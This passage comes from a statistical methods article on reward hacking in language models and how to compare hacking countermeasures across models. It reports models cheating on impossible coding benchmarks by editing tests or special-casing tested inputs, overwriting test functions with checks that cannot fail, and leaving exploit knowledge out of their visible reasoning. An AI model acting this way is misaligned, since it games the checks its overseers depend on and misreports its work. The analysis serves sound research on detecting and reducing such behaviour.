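The probe shows the model a finished exploit and asks it to explain the exploit, which is easier than inventing one, and the third question points towards the flaw. The probe score is therefore not the probability that a model finds an exploit, and dividing the hack rate by it, which gives 59% for Llama and 83% for the 14B Qwen model (computed), does not measure how often a model uses the exploits it finds. The score also depends on which solutions are in the set and on the cutoff of 4. The judges rate how clear and specific an answer is without access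 to any test results, so a confident wrong answer could score well on the first two questions. Instruction tuning teaches models to answer questions clearly, which could account for part of Llama's high score, and for the higher scores of the instruction-tuned models in all three families.

EleutherAI's researchers found the Llama family significantly worse than Qwen at finding exploits on request. This result also shows that models' ability to explain exploits can differ greatly from their ability to find them. The environments and model versions may have differed between the two kinds of test, but a ranking of models by one cannot replace a ranking by the other.

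The probe still helps predict a model's later behaviour. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with a high probe score hacked 37% of the time twenty training steps later. The probe also detects knowledge that a model does not mention while working. About a third of the exploit explanations that models gave when asked directly were missing from their reasoning during the task, so a researcher who checks only the reasoning will miss many discovered exploits.

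### Removing the honest route

ImpossibleBench deals with the first factor by making honest success impossible. Zhong and colleagues took coding tasks from LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects), then either changed one expected value in the tests or added a test that contradicted another. They told the models to follow the written specification and not to edit the tests. A model can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

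No model can solve any ImpossibleBench task honestly, so differences in cheating can come only from finding and using exploits. The benchmark does not separate these two. Coding ability still matters, since models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, probably because cheating in a complicated project also requires understanding the code. In Thaman's study, by contrast, models hacked more on harder tasks, but the exploits stayed the same. In ImpossibleBench, honest success was already impossible, so greater difficulty could only make the exploit harder.

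Cheating rates vary at least as much between task sets as between models. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks when the tests had a single changed value. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%.

The three baselines are nearly equal, so they cannot explain why the models responded differently to countermeasures. When Zhong and colleagues let the models stop and flag a faulty task for human attention, cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only, however, worked particularly well on Opus 4.1. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also used tricks that read-only access does not block, such as returning a special answer for the tested input. Ranking these models by how well they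 respond to countermeasures in general would therefore make little sense.

The effect of prompt wording also varied by model and benchmark. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, both GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with the loosest wording. The strictest wording, which included an instruction to stop and explain any faulty test, lowered GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. On SWE-bench, the strictest wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

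Some of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests because the altered test files did not run properly. The benchmark's quality check missed these files because it required the altered tests to fail on the original solution, and a broken file always fails. If a model cheats on half of the working contradictory tasks and can't pass any of the broken ones, its measured rate across all 348 will be about 41% instead of 50% (computed). A model that edits test files might repair a broken one and pass, so the error may differ across models.

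Tasks that can also be solved honestly are more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the hack rate by 6.2 points on average, but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 8.3 points. The prompt might have made this model more willing to cheat, or it might have drawn the model's attention to the shortcuts. Measuring how often the model finds the shortcuts with and without the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

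### Comparing effects on exploits the models can find

After measuring discovery for each problem, a researcher can compare countermeasures on the problems where the untreated model can hack. In the invented example below, 50 of 100 problems have an easy exploit and the other 50 have a hard one. The small model finds only the easy exploits, and the large model finds both kinds. Neither model can solve the problems honestly.

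| Problems | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy exploit | 40% to 10% | 40% to 10% |
| Hard exploit | 0% to 0% | 40% to 30% |
| All problems | 20% to 5% | 40% to 20% |

The countermeasure works equally well for both models on the problems that both can exploit. Over all problems, it removes 75% of the small model's hacking and 50% of the large model's (computed), which makes it appear to weaken with scale. This difference comes entirely from hard exploits that the small model never found.

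Both results are correct. The result for shared problems shows whether a larger model responds differently to the countermeasure when faced with the same exploit. Someone deciding whether to deploy the large model needs the result for all problems, because its hack rate will still be 20%. Restricting the comparison to shared problems also skews it toward easy exploits, so a paper should report how many problems remain and which kinds dropped out.

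A cutoff for "can find the exploit" discards information, since a model may find one exploit in nearly every attempt and another only occasionally. Weighting avoids this. If *b* and *t* are the hack rates on a problem without and with the countermeasure, and *w* is the measured discovery rate on that problem, the weighted reduction is

Σ *w*(*b* − *t*) / Σ *w*,

summed over all problems. A problem on which the model finds the exploit 80% of the time then counts four times as much as one on which it does so 20% of the time. If each model has its own weights, however, the large model's average will include hard exploits that the small model's does not. One solution is to give each problem the same weight for both models, such as the lower of their two discovery rates. Discovery rates measured with the probe of Beigi and colleagues could serve as rough weights, but it would be wrong to divide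 a hack rate by them.

The attempts used to select or weight problems must be separate from those used to measure the baseline. Suppose a model hacks in 2% of attempts on every problem, and a countermeasure has no effect. A researcher makes 16 untreated attempts at each problem and keeps the problems with at least one hack. The hack rate on the selected problems will average 7.2% in those same attempts and 2% in new attempts with the countermeasure, so the useless countermeasure will seem to remove 72% of the hacking. For a model that hacks in 20% of attempts, the same calculation gives an apparent reduction of only 3%. If the smaller model has the lower hack rate, this mistake alone will make the countermeasure seem less effective on the larger model. Measuring the baseline on a fresh set of untreated attempts at the selected problems removes the bias.

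### Why discovery has to be measured without the countermeasure

Measuring discovery again after treatment, and studying only the problems on which the treated model can still find an exploit, gives misleading results whenever the countermeasure changes discovery. This selection removes the problems on which the countermeasure worked.

Suppose an untreated model can exploit 100 problems. It hacks 90% of the time on the 20 with the easiest exploits and 50% of the time on the other 80, or 58% overall. A countermeasure makes it unable to find the 80 harder exploits and changes nothing else. Its hack rate across all 100 problems falls to 18%, a relative reduction of 69%. If the researcher counts only the 20 problems that the treated model can still exploit, the rate is 90% with or without the countermeasure, so the countermeasure appears useless. If the researcher compares each version of the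 model on the problems that version can exploit, hacking appears to rise from 58% to 90%.

Beigi and colleagues' experiments with changed rewards show that two treatments can reduce hacking about equally but have very different effects on a model's knowledge of the exploit. They started with a model that had a hack rate of 40% and a probe score of 0.74, and continued its training in several ways. With reward from the complete test suite, hacking fell to 3%, but the probe score stayed at about 0.73. With random rewards, the rate of hack-like answers fell to between 4% and 7%, and the probe score fell towards 0.15, about its level before the model had learned to hack. Both treatments removed more than 80% of the hacking (computed). A comparison limited to exploits that the treated model still had knowledge of would credit the first treatment with nearly all of its reduction in hacking, and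 the second with much less.

How much a model still knows about the exploit may affect how quickly it relapses. When Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed reward after 80 steps of training with the correct one, the model returned to a hack rate of 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps originally. They did not restore the flawed reward for the model trained on random rewards, so it is unknown whether that model would have relapsed more slowly.

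Many other countermeasures could affect whether a model finds the exploit. Hiding the tests makes an exploit harder to find, and filtering cheating examples out of the training data can keep a model from learning it. A penalty that works from the start of training also keeps a model from getting the practice that makes an untreated model good at hacking. Countermeasures can also change which answers earn reward, which is another reason not to count hacks only among rewarded answers.

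For a training-time countermeasure, it is safest to measure discovery on the starting model, which the treated and untreated runs share. If that model finds too few exploits, the researcher can choose the problems using separate untreated runs, then use the same problems for both conditions. Discovery after treatment is still worth reporting separately, because it helps show whether the countermeasure removed the model's ability to hack or only stopped the model from using it.

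## Choosing between absolute, relative and odds-based effects

Even with trustworthy hack rates for each model, a researcher still has to decide how to compare the countermeasure's effects. The four common measures can rank the same two models differently, and which one is fair depends on how the countermeasure works.

### Four measures and what they predict

Let *b* again be the baseline hack rate and *t* the rate with the countermeasure. The table applies each measure to the two invented models from the opening section, whose hack rates fell from 4% to 2% (small) and from 60% to 36% (large). The last column gives the treated rate the large model would have had if the effect had been the same as in the small one (computed):

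| Measure | Formula | Small | Large | Predicted rate for large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | *b* − *t* | 2 points | 24 points | 58% |
| Relative reduction | (*b* − *t*)/*b* | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Non-hacking ratio | (1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 59% |
| Odds ratio | [*t*/(1 − *t*)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)] | 0.49 | 0.38 | 42% |

The large model actually ended at 36%, so by three of the four measures the countermeasure worked better on it than on the small model. (A hazard ratio, which compares how soon hacking starts, answers a different question.)

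The absolute reduction measures how many hacks the countermeasure prevents. In 1,000 attempts, the countermeasure prevents 240 hacks by the large model and 20 by the small one. Anyone deciding whether it is worth its drawbacks needs these numbers, but they are seldom a good guide to its effect on a model with a very different baseline. The other three measures might carry over to such a model.

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, describe each measure by the function that turns a new baseline into a predicted treated rate. For a new baseline *B*, a constant relative reduction predicts *B* × *t*/*b*, and a constant non-hacking ratio predicts 1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*). If θ is the odds ratio, a constant odds ratio predicts

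*B*θ / (1 − *B* + *B*θ).

A prediction is accurate only if the effect measure has the same value in both models, so Huitfeldt and colleagues put stability above every other consideration when choosing a measure. If we use the large model's result to predict the small model's treated rate, the absolute reduction gives −20% and the non-hacking ratio gives −54%, both impossible because a rate can't be negative. The relative reduction gives 2.4% and the odds ratio gives 1.5% (computed).

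Odds ratios are easy to misread when hacking is common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a guide for health researchers, includes a study of a medical test meant to reduce antibiotic use. Without the test, 78% of patients took antibiotics. The odds ratio was 0.50, which could be misread as a halving of antibiotic use. The ratio of the two rates was 0.82, so use fell by only 18%. At low rates the two ratios are nearly equal, as they are for the small model in the table (0.49 and 0.50).

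### One countermeasure in four models

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested the same countermeasure on four models with baseline hack rates between 75.2% and 99.9%. Their environment closely resembles the one in *Steering RL Training*, with the same loophole and rewards, including 3.5 for a successful hack. Training lasted 200 steps, with sixteen answers to each of sixteen problems per step, or 51,200 answers in total (computed).

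Without a countermeasure, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B went through three phases with all five seeds. In roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but kept real checks, which their own solutions failed. Next they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that cannot fail. They seem to have relapsed because honest attempts rarely earned reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never relapsed, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, both models relapsed sooner.

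Their countermeasure, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward for answers during which the model's internal activations resemble shortcut-taking. To find out what that looks like, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair describes gaming a measure, and the other describes doing the job properly. The average difference in activations between the two, calculated from 60 of the pairs, gives a direction inside the model, and projecting an answer's activations onto it gives a shortcut score. The score is then standardized within each group of answers to give *z*. In the multiplicative version, if *z* is above zero, the reward *r* becomes

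*r*′ = *r* × (1 − ασ(*z*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Other answers keep their reward, and the algorithm compares each answer with the group average as usual. According to the paper, the activations come from the last token (word or part of a word) of the prompt. These would be identical for all sixteen answers to a problem, so the experiments presumably used a token from the answer instead, and anyone repeating them would need to check this.

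The constant α sets the strength of the countermeasure. With α = 2, the reward is negative whenever *z* is positive, because σ(*z*) is then above one half. A successful hack with *z* = 1 would earn 3.5 without the countermeasure, about 0.9 with α = 1 and about −1.6 with α = 2 (computed). This probably explains why Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2. Wu and Tang chose α = 2 based on the Phi-4-mini results and used it for the other models too, so it may not be the best setting for those models.

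After training, they measured hack rates on test problems with run_tests() still open to overwriting. The effects in this table are computed from their rates, and the last column is the reciprocal of the odds ratio:

| Model | Baseline | With countermeasure | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Fold reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 63.8 points | 80.9% | 21.0 |
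| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 75.0 points | 75.1% | about 3,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 60.9 points | 77.1% | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 59.2 points | 78.7% | 15.9 |

The two Qwen models are the only pair from the same family. From 4B to 8B, the absolute reduction and the fold reduction in odds shrink, while the relative reduction grows. A paper could therefore use the same four rates to report that the countermeasure gets slightly weaker or slightly stronger with scale.

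The odds ratio and the relative reduction can rank models differently because the odds ratio also depends on the rate of attempts without a hack. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, point out that an odds ratio is the product of two simpler ratios, one for the event and one for its absence. In Qwen3-4B, the hack rate fell by a factor of 4.36 and the non-hacking rate rose by a factor of 3.90, which multiply to 17.0. In Qwen3-8B, the factors were 4.70 and 3.39, which multiply to 15.9 (computed). The hack rate fell by a larger factor in Qwen3-8B, but the odds of hacking fell by a smaller one because the models differed proportionally more in how much the non-hacking rate rose.

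These differences may well be noise. Changing the 8B model's treated rate by less than two points would reverse any one of the three trends. Even with 1,000 independent answers, a rate of 16% has a standard error of about 1.2 points (both computed), and training runs vary as well. Wu and Tang give a single figure for each condition, with no confidence interval. They also tried an additive version of the countermeasure, which subtracts an amount proportional to *z* from the reward. It lowered hacking to 47.9% in the 4B model and 44.0% in the 8B model. The absolute reductions were nearly equal (31.1 and 31.2 points), but the 8B model again had a slightly larger relative reduction and a smaller fold reduction in odds (computed).

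The absolute and relative measures disagree more for Phi-4-mini and Llama. Phi-4-mini has the largest absolute reduction in the table and the smallest relative reduction. Its baseline hack rate is higher than Llama's, so it could fall by more percentage points. Wu and Tang tested two other countermeasures on these models: a penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as judge, and a method that removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes. For these two and both versions of Advantage Modification, the absolute reduction is larger in Phi-4-mini and the relative reduction is larger in Llama (computed).

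The 3,000-fold reduction in Phi-4-mini's odds of hacking is nearly meaningless because it depends heavily on the last tenth of a point in the 99.9% baseline. The reduction would be about 2,000-fold if the unrounded baseline was 99.85% and about 6,000-fold if it was 99.95% (computed). The relative reduction is 75.1% in either case.

Relative reductions, by contrast, can mislead when the baseline is low. Wu and Tang also trained Phi-4-mini and Llama without the loophole, then made it available during testing. Phi-4-mini hacked 2.5% of the time and Llama 1.9%. Removing the shortcut direction changed these rates to 5.3% and 1.0%. The method therefore more than doubled hacking in one model and nearly halved it in the other (computed), although neither rate moved by more than three percentage points. With multiplicative Advantage Modification, the rates were 2.7% and 1.8%.

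The no-loophole runs are still useful as a reference for the normalized effect, which is the share of trained-in hacking that Advantage Modification removed. This share was 77% in Phi-4-mini and 83% in Llama (computed), which puts the two models in the same order as relative reduction does.

### How the mechanism decides which measure stays constant

None of these measures is constant for every countermeasure. In the table below, four invented countermeasures each have the same effect on two models, in the sense that they do the same thing to both. The baselines are 8% and 72%, and a different measure stays constant in each row (computed):

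| What the countermeasure does | Low baseline | High baseline | Constant measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves exploit use | 8% to 4% | 72% to 36% | Relative reduction |
| Blocks an exploit used in 6% of attempts | 8% to 2% | 72% to 66% | Absolute reduction |
| Cuts the odds of hacking to a quarter | 8% to 2.1% | 72% to 39.1% | Odds ratio |
| Turns a tenth of other attempts into hacks | 8% to 17.2% | 72% to 74.8% | Non-hacking ratio |

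Suppose that neither of two models can solve the tasks honestly, that the small model finds an exploit in 10% of attempts and the large one in 90%, and that both use 80% of the exploits they find. Their baseline hack rates are then 8% and 72%. If a countermeasure lowers exploit use to 40% without affecting discovery, both hack rates halve. The relative reduction is therefore the same for both models, which is correct because they differ only in how often they find exploits. But the absolute reduction is 4 percentage points for the small model and 36 for the large one, and the odds fall 2.1-fold and 4.6-fold respectively (computed). Anyone using either of these measures would report that the countermeasure works better at larger scale.

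Relative reduction is misleading when a developer patches one exploit that both models use equally often. In the table, the patch removes 75% of the small model's hacking but only 8% of the large model's, because the large model uses other exploits more often. These figures hold only if neither model switches to another exploit after the patch, and the coding model that Beigi and colleagues patched and retrained did switch. The low relative reduction still matters to whoever deploys the large model, but it doesn't mean the patch worked less well on the exploit it was meant to close.

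A constant odds ratio is right when a countermeasure makes hacking less attractive by a fixed amount. If the log-odds of hacking on a given problem equal a score for hacking minus a score for trying honestly, then lowering the hacking score by 1.39 cuts the odds to a quarter, whatever they were before. The hack rate changes most in the middle of the range. A model that starts at 50% drops to 20%, but one that starts at 99.9% still hacks 99.6% of the time (computed).

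Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight β on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If such training continued until no further improvement was possible, the probability of each answer would be proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Subtracting a penalty *c* from the reward for every hack would then multiply the odds of hacking on each problem by exactly exp(−*c*/β), regardless of the baseline. Real training usually stops long before that point. Wu and Tang set β to 0.001, so a penalty of 3 would multiply the odds by exp(−3000), which is effectively zero, and no run of 200 steps gets anywhere near this. The formula is therefore a reason to consider odds ratios, but not evidence that they are constant in practice.

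Even if a countermeasure has the same odds ratio on every problem, the odds ratio calculated from average hack rates can differ between models. Suppose that a countermeasure cuts the odds of hacking ninefold on every problem. One model hacks 50% of the time on every problem, and its rate falls to 10%. Another hacks 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% on the rest, so its average is also 50%. Its rates on the two halves fall to 50% and 1.2%, which average 25.6%, so the odds calculated from its averages fall only 2.9-fold. The countermeasure appears about three times as strong in the first model, even though both models have the same average baseline and the same effect on every problem. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a drug's odds ratio is about 0.17 for women and for men but 0.26 for everyone together.

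An effect measure is collapsible if the overall effect is always a weighted average of the subgroup effects. The absolute reduction, relative reduction and non-hacking ratio are collapsible, but the odds ratio is not. An analysis based on odds should therefore estimate the effect within each problem before averaging.

### Countermeasures that create hacks

A countermeasure can also cause hacking, for example when a model learns of a trick from a prompt that forbids it. In the last row of the table, a tenth of the attempts that would not have been hacks become hacks. This raises the hack rate by 9.2 percentage points in the low-baseline model and 2.8 in the high-baseline model. The increases differ only because the low-baseline model had more non-hacking attempts to begin with. In both models, 90% of those attempts stay free of hacking.

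Colnet and colleagues explain the same point with Russian roulette. Each player has a one in six chance of dying, but the game adds no deaths among people who would have died of something else in the same period. It therefore adds fewer than 17 deaths per 100 people in a group with a high death rate. In every group, the survival rate falls to five sixths of what it would have been.

Many countermeasures probably prevent some hacks and create others. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, work with two shares, which can be written here as *G*, the share of would-be hacks that remain hacks, and *K*, the share of other attempts that become hacks. The treated rate is then

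*t* = *bG* + (1 − *b*)*K*.

If a countermeasure only prevents hacks, *K* is zero and *t*/*b* equals *G*, so the relative reduction is the same for any two models with the same *G*. If it only creates hacks, *G* is one and the non-hacking ratio equals 1 − *K*. If it does both, no simple measure is constant across baselines. Suppose a warning prevents half of all would-be hacks and turns 5% of other attempts into hacks. It lowers a baseline of 60% to 32%, raises a baseline of 4% to 6.8%, and has no net effect at a baseline of about 9%. A researcher could conclude that the warning backfires on small models and works on large ones, although its effect on each kind of attempt is the same. Huitfeldt and colleagues give an extreme example in which the same treatment doubles the risk for a group with a baseline of 0.5% and removes about three quarters of it for a group with a baseline of 5%.

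The two hack rates alone do not determine *G* and *K*. A fall from 60% to 32% could also come from a countermeasure that prevents 47% of hacks and creates none (computed). Unlike doctors, researchers who study language models can repeat the same problem hundreds of times with and without the countermeasure. If a model never hacks a problem in 50 attempts without a warning but often hacks it with one, the warning is creating hacks. This check fails when the countermeasure prevents and creates hacks on the same problem, since the two effects cancel. It would still be worth running on results like those in *BAITBENCH*, where a prompt lowered hacking on average but raised it in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

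### The debate over which measure transfers

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about how to apply a trial's result to patients with a different baseline risk. In 1958 the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed comparing the number of people a treatment affected with the number it could have affected. The second number counts the people who would otherwise have died if the treatment prevents deaths, and those who would otherwise have lived if it causes them. Her approach leads to the relative reduction for helpful treatments and the non-event ratio for harmful ones.

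The choice of measure can greatly change the predicted effect. Huitfeldt and colleagues imagine a drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3% in a trial, and ask what the risk on the drug will be in a population where the baseline is 10%. Holding the risk ratio constant gives 15%, holding the odds ratio constant gives 14.4%, and holding the ratio of people without the side effect constant gives 10.9%. If the drug never prevents the side effect, Sheps's reasoning supports 10.9%. The drug causes the side effect in one in 98 of the trial patients who would otherwise have avoided it, and there is no obvious reason for this share to rise just because more people would have the side effect without the drug.

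The main argument for Sheps's rule is that it follows from a plausible mechanism. Huitfeldt and colleagues suppose that each person either has or lacks a hidden trait that makes a drug work, such as an infection with a susceptible strain of bacteria. If the trait is equally common in two groups and unrelated to baseline risk, the matching ratio will be the same in both. They call these assumptions strong. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) adds that researchers in fields from entomology to computer science independently reached the same idea. Their agreement makes the idea natural, but it is poor evidence that the assumptions hold for any particular treatment.

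It is doubtful that a reward-hacking countermeasure stops the same share of would-be hacks in every model. A monitor might catch 80% of a small model's hacks but only 50% of a large model's because the large model hides them better. The relative reduction would then fall with scale because the countermeasure works less well on larger models, not because their baseline hack rates differ.

Another objection, which Huitfeldt and colleagues raise against their own approach, is that the answer depends on whether one adds or removes the treatment. In the example of halved exploit use, adding the countermeasure prevents half of the hacks in both models, but removing it turns 4% of the small model's non-hacking attempts into hacks and 56% of the large model's (computed). Developers normally start with an untreated model and add a countermeasure, so adding is usually the natural direction to use.

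Colnet and colleagues argue for the absolute reduction by proving that, among collapsible measures, it is essentially the only one that can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline both within subgroups and in the population as a whole. A researcher applying it to a new population needs to adjust only for characteristics that change the effect. Most other measures also need adjustment for characteristics that change the baseline. The relative reduction needs it because its overall value gives more weight to subgroups with higher baselines. This weighting made the countermeasure look better on the small model in the earlier example of easy and hard exploits.

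The proof is of little use when the absolute reduction depends on the baseline, which is common for rates confined between 0% and 100%. Colnet and colleagues accept this and illustrate it with Russian roulette. For effects that only help or only harm, they recommend the same ratios as Sheps, applied within subgroups. Their main medical example also fits Sheps's rule. A blood-pressure treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients with baseline risks of 1.5% and 20%, although the absolute reductions were 0.6 and 8 percentage points.

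The odds ratio never predicts an impossible rate, gives the same comparison whether one counts hacks or non-hacks, and is what logistic regression estimates. The UK AI Security Institute is among those who prefer it. Huitfeldt and colleagues object that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep it constant. This objection is weaker for language models, which choose each token by comparing scores much as in the log-odds example, but averaging over tasks is still a problem.

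Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, object that the assumptions of a constant relative risk and a constant odds ratio rest only on empirical considerations, with no theory to support either. They derive a curve in which patients at moderate risk benefit most. A countermeasure could behave this way if models that rarely hack have little hacking to reduce and models that nearly always hack are hard to change. However, Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, so a very high baseline is not always hard to reduce.

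Comparing how much each measure varies across past studies does not settle which one to use. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, note that researchers often consider absolute differences less stable than ratios, but that others have challenged the arguments for this. One difficulty is that tests for variation are expected to reject constant absolute differences more often than constant odds ratios. The non-hacking ratio has the opposite problem, because it stays close to 1 whenever hacking is rare. A countermeasure that halves a 4% baseline has a ratio of 1.02, and one that does nothing has a ratio of 1, so the measure can look stable across models with low baselines even if the countermeasure works in only some of them.

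Shannin and Brumback compare two ratios instead of choosing one measure. They calculate the ratio for the event and the ratio for its absence, which they call the other relative risk, and check whether both show the stronger effect in the same group. If they do, the absolute difference and the odds ratio will also show the stronger effect in that group. When they drew all four rates at random between 0% and 100%, the two ratios agreed five times out of six, though real rates are not random in this way. The two ratios disagree for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and for the two invented models at the start of this section.

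If these measures all give the same scale trend, the trend does not depend on the choice among them. It could still reflect noise or a difference in how often the models find exploits. If the measures disagree, this check can't determine which one is right.

### Choosing in advance and reporting the rates

*Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) recommends using subject knowledge to choose what to assume carries over between populations before starting the analysis. It applies the results of a screening trial to a wider population. A method that assumed the trial's outcomes would carry over underestimated the risk of death within six years by about 7%. The alternative is to carry over only the risk ratio and apply it to the wider population's own baseline. When carrying a countermeasure's effect from a smaller model to a larger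 one, this means measuring the larger model's baseline hack rate rather than using the smaller model's.

The choice of measure then follows from the purpose of the comparison and the way the countermeasure is likely to work:

- To decide whether to deploy a countermeasure on a particular model, use the absolute reduction in that model.
- To compare countermeasures that stop a share of would-be hacks, such as a monitor that blocks the answers it flags, use the relative reduction.
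- If the countermeasure mainly creates hacks, use the non-hacking ratio.
- If it shifts the balance between hacking and honest work by a fixed amount on each problem, use odds ratios estimated within problems.
- If the mechanism is unknown or works in both directions, report the hacking and non-hacking ratios together, and claim a scale trend only if they agree on its direction.

For most countermeasures meant to prevent hacking, the relative reduction is a sensible default if the baseline is well above zero and there is no sign of new hacks. For a penalty during training, it may be better to compare the share of runs that hack than the average hack rate over all answers. The same four measures apply to that share.

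Whichever measure it uses, a paper should report the baseline and treated rates for every model, with the number of attempts and hacks behind each rate and separate figures for each training run. Shannin and Brumback cite a survey of 222 medical papers in which 35% did not report the underlying risks and 13% did not give enough information to calculate them, so readers could not switch to another measure. Wu and Tang report their rates, which makes the comparisons above possible, but a baseline of 99.9% could mean one answer without a hack in 1,000 or ten in 10,000. Readers would need the counts to judge how uncertain the 3,000-fold reduction is.

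## Handling hack rates near 0% and near 100%

A model that never hacks cannot show a reduction, however good the countermeasure is. This is called a floor effect. The absolute reduction is zero, and the relative reduction and odds ratio are undefined because both require dividing by zero.

A ceiling effect can hide changes in hack rates near 100%. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), language models play text games with planted exploits. The main comparison has each model play three games in a row and counts the series as a hack if the model hacks in any of them. Suppose a countermeasure halves the chance of hacking in each game, and the games are independent. For a model that starts at 10% per game, the rate per series falls from 27% to 14%, a relative reduction of 47%. For a model that starts at 90%, it falls only from 99.9% to 83%, a relative reduction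 of 17%, because the model still hacks often enough that most series contain a hack. Reporting the rate per game as well would show that the countermeasure halved hacking in both models.

Saturation mostly hides weak effects. Wu and Tang's countermeasure was strong enough to lower Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 99.9%, but a warning that only slightly reduced the model's tendency to hack might have barely changed the measured rate.

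### What zero hacks can rule out

A measured rate of 0% only means that no hack occurred in the attempts that somebody made. If the true hack rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no hacks in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Papers more often give a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which allows 2.5% of error at each end, and its upper limit is about 3.7/*n*. The table compares them (computed):

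| Attempts, no hacks | Rule of three | Exact one-sided limit | Exact two-sided limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 31% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% |

The same limits apply in reverse near 100%. If a model hacks in 30 of 30 attempts, its true hack rate is at least 88% by the two-sided limit.

Thaman found no hacks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 on his standard tasks and gives an upper limit of 1.3% for their hack rates. That limit fits 275 observations per model (240 single steps and 35 chains of steps, computed from his description of the tests). DeepSeek-V3's hack rate of 0.6% is below that limit, so these results don't show that either Claude model hacks less than V3.

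All these limits assume independent attempts. Thaman's 240 steps come from 40 task instances with six steps each. If a model always behaved the same way throughout an instance, the 240 steps would count as only 40 observations, and the upper limit would be 8.8% (computed). For a countermeasure applied during training, each training run is one observation, so ten runs that produced no hacking model are still compatible with a recipe that produces one 31% of the time.

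### Corrections for zero counts

An odds ratio is also hard to use when only the treated model has no hacks. Suppose the untreated model hacks in 5 of 200 attempts and the treated model in 0 of 200. The estimated odds ratio is zero, and its logarithm, which most statistical models use, is minus infinity. The usual fix, the Haldane–Anscombe correction, adds 0.5 to all four counts (hacks and non-hacks in both conditions). The estimated odds of hacking then fall 11-fold, but this figure depends heavily on the number added. Adding 1 gives a 6-fold fall, and adding 0.1 gives a 52-fold fall.

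A constant of 0.5 is defensible because it removes most of the bias in estimated log-odds when counts are reasonably large. But when no hacks are observed, the estimate depends mainly on the constant chosen. An exact interval for the odds ratio in this example runs from 0 to about 1.1, so the data are compatible with anything from complete elimination of hacking to a slight increase.

The correction can create an apparent effect when there is no evidence of one. If a researcher makes 100 untreated attempts and 1,000 treated ones and finds no hacks in either set, adding 0.5 to each count of hacks and non-hacks reduces the odds about tenfold, only because the numbers of attempts differ. These results contain no information about the odds ratio, so an analysis of several models should not include them as a data point. Where an analysis does need a correction, repeating it with a different constant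 will show how much the result depends on the constant.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

For a baseline *b* and a treated rate *t*, the number of independent attempts needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*b*(1 − *b*) + *t*(1 − *t*)] / (*b* − *t*)².

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a halving from 40% to 20% takes about 80 attempts per condition, compared with about 2,300 for 2% to 1% and about 7,800 for 0.6% to 0.3% (all computed). The relative reduction is the same, but a low baseline produces far fewer hacks in the same number of attempts.

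Thaman estimates that one episode with a frontier model costs $5 to $50. At those prices, both conditions together would cost $800 to $8,000 for the model with a 40% baseline hack rate and $23,000 to $230,000 for the model with a 2% rate (computed). A study that runs the same number of episodes on every model will therefore find significant effects mainly in models that hack a lot. If larger models hack more, the countermeasure will seem to work only above a certain model size.

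When hacking is rare and both conditions have the same number of attempts, the baseline needs at least six hacks for a reduction to be significant at the 0.05 level, even if the countermeasure eliminates hacking. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06 for five hacks against none and 0.03 for six against none (computed).

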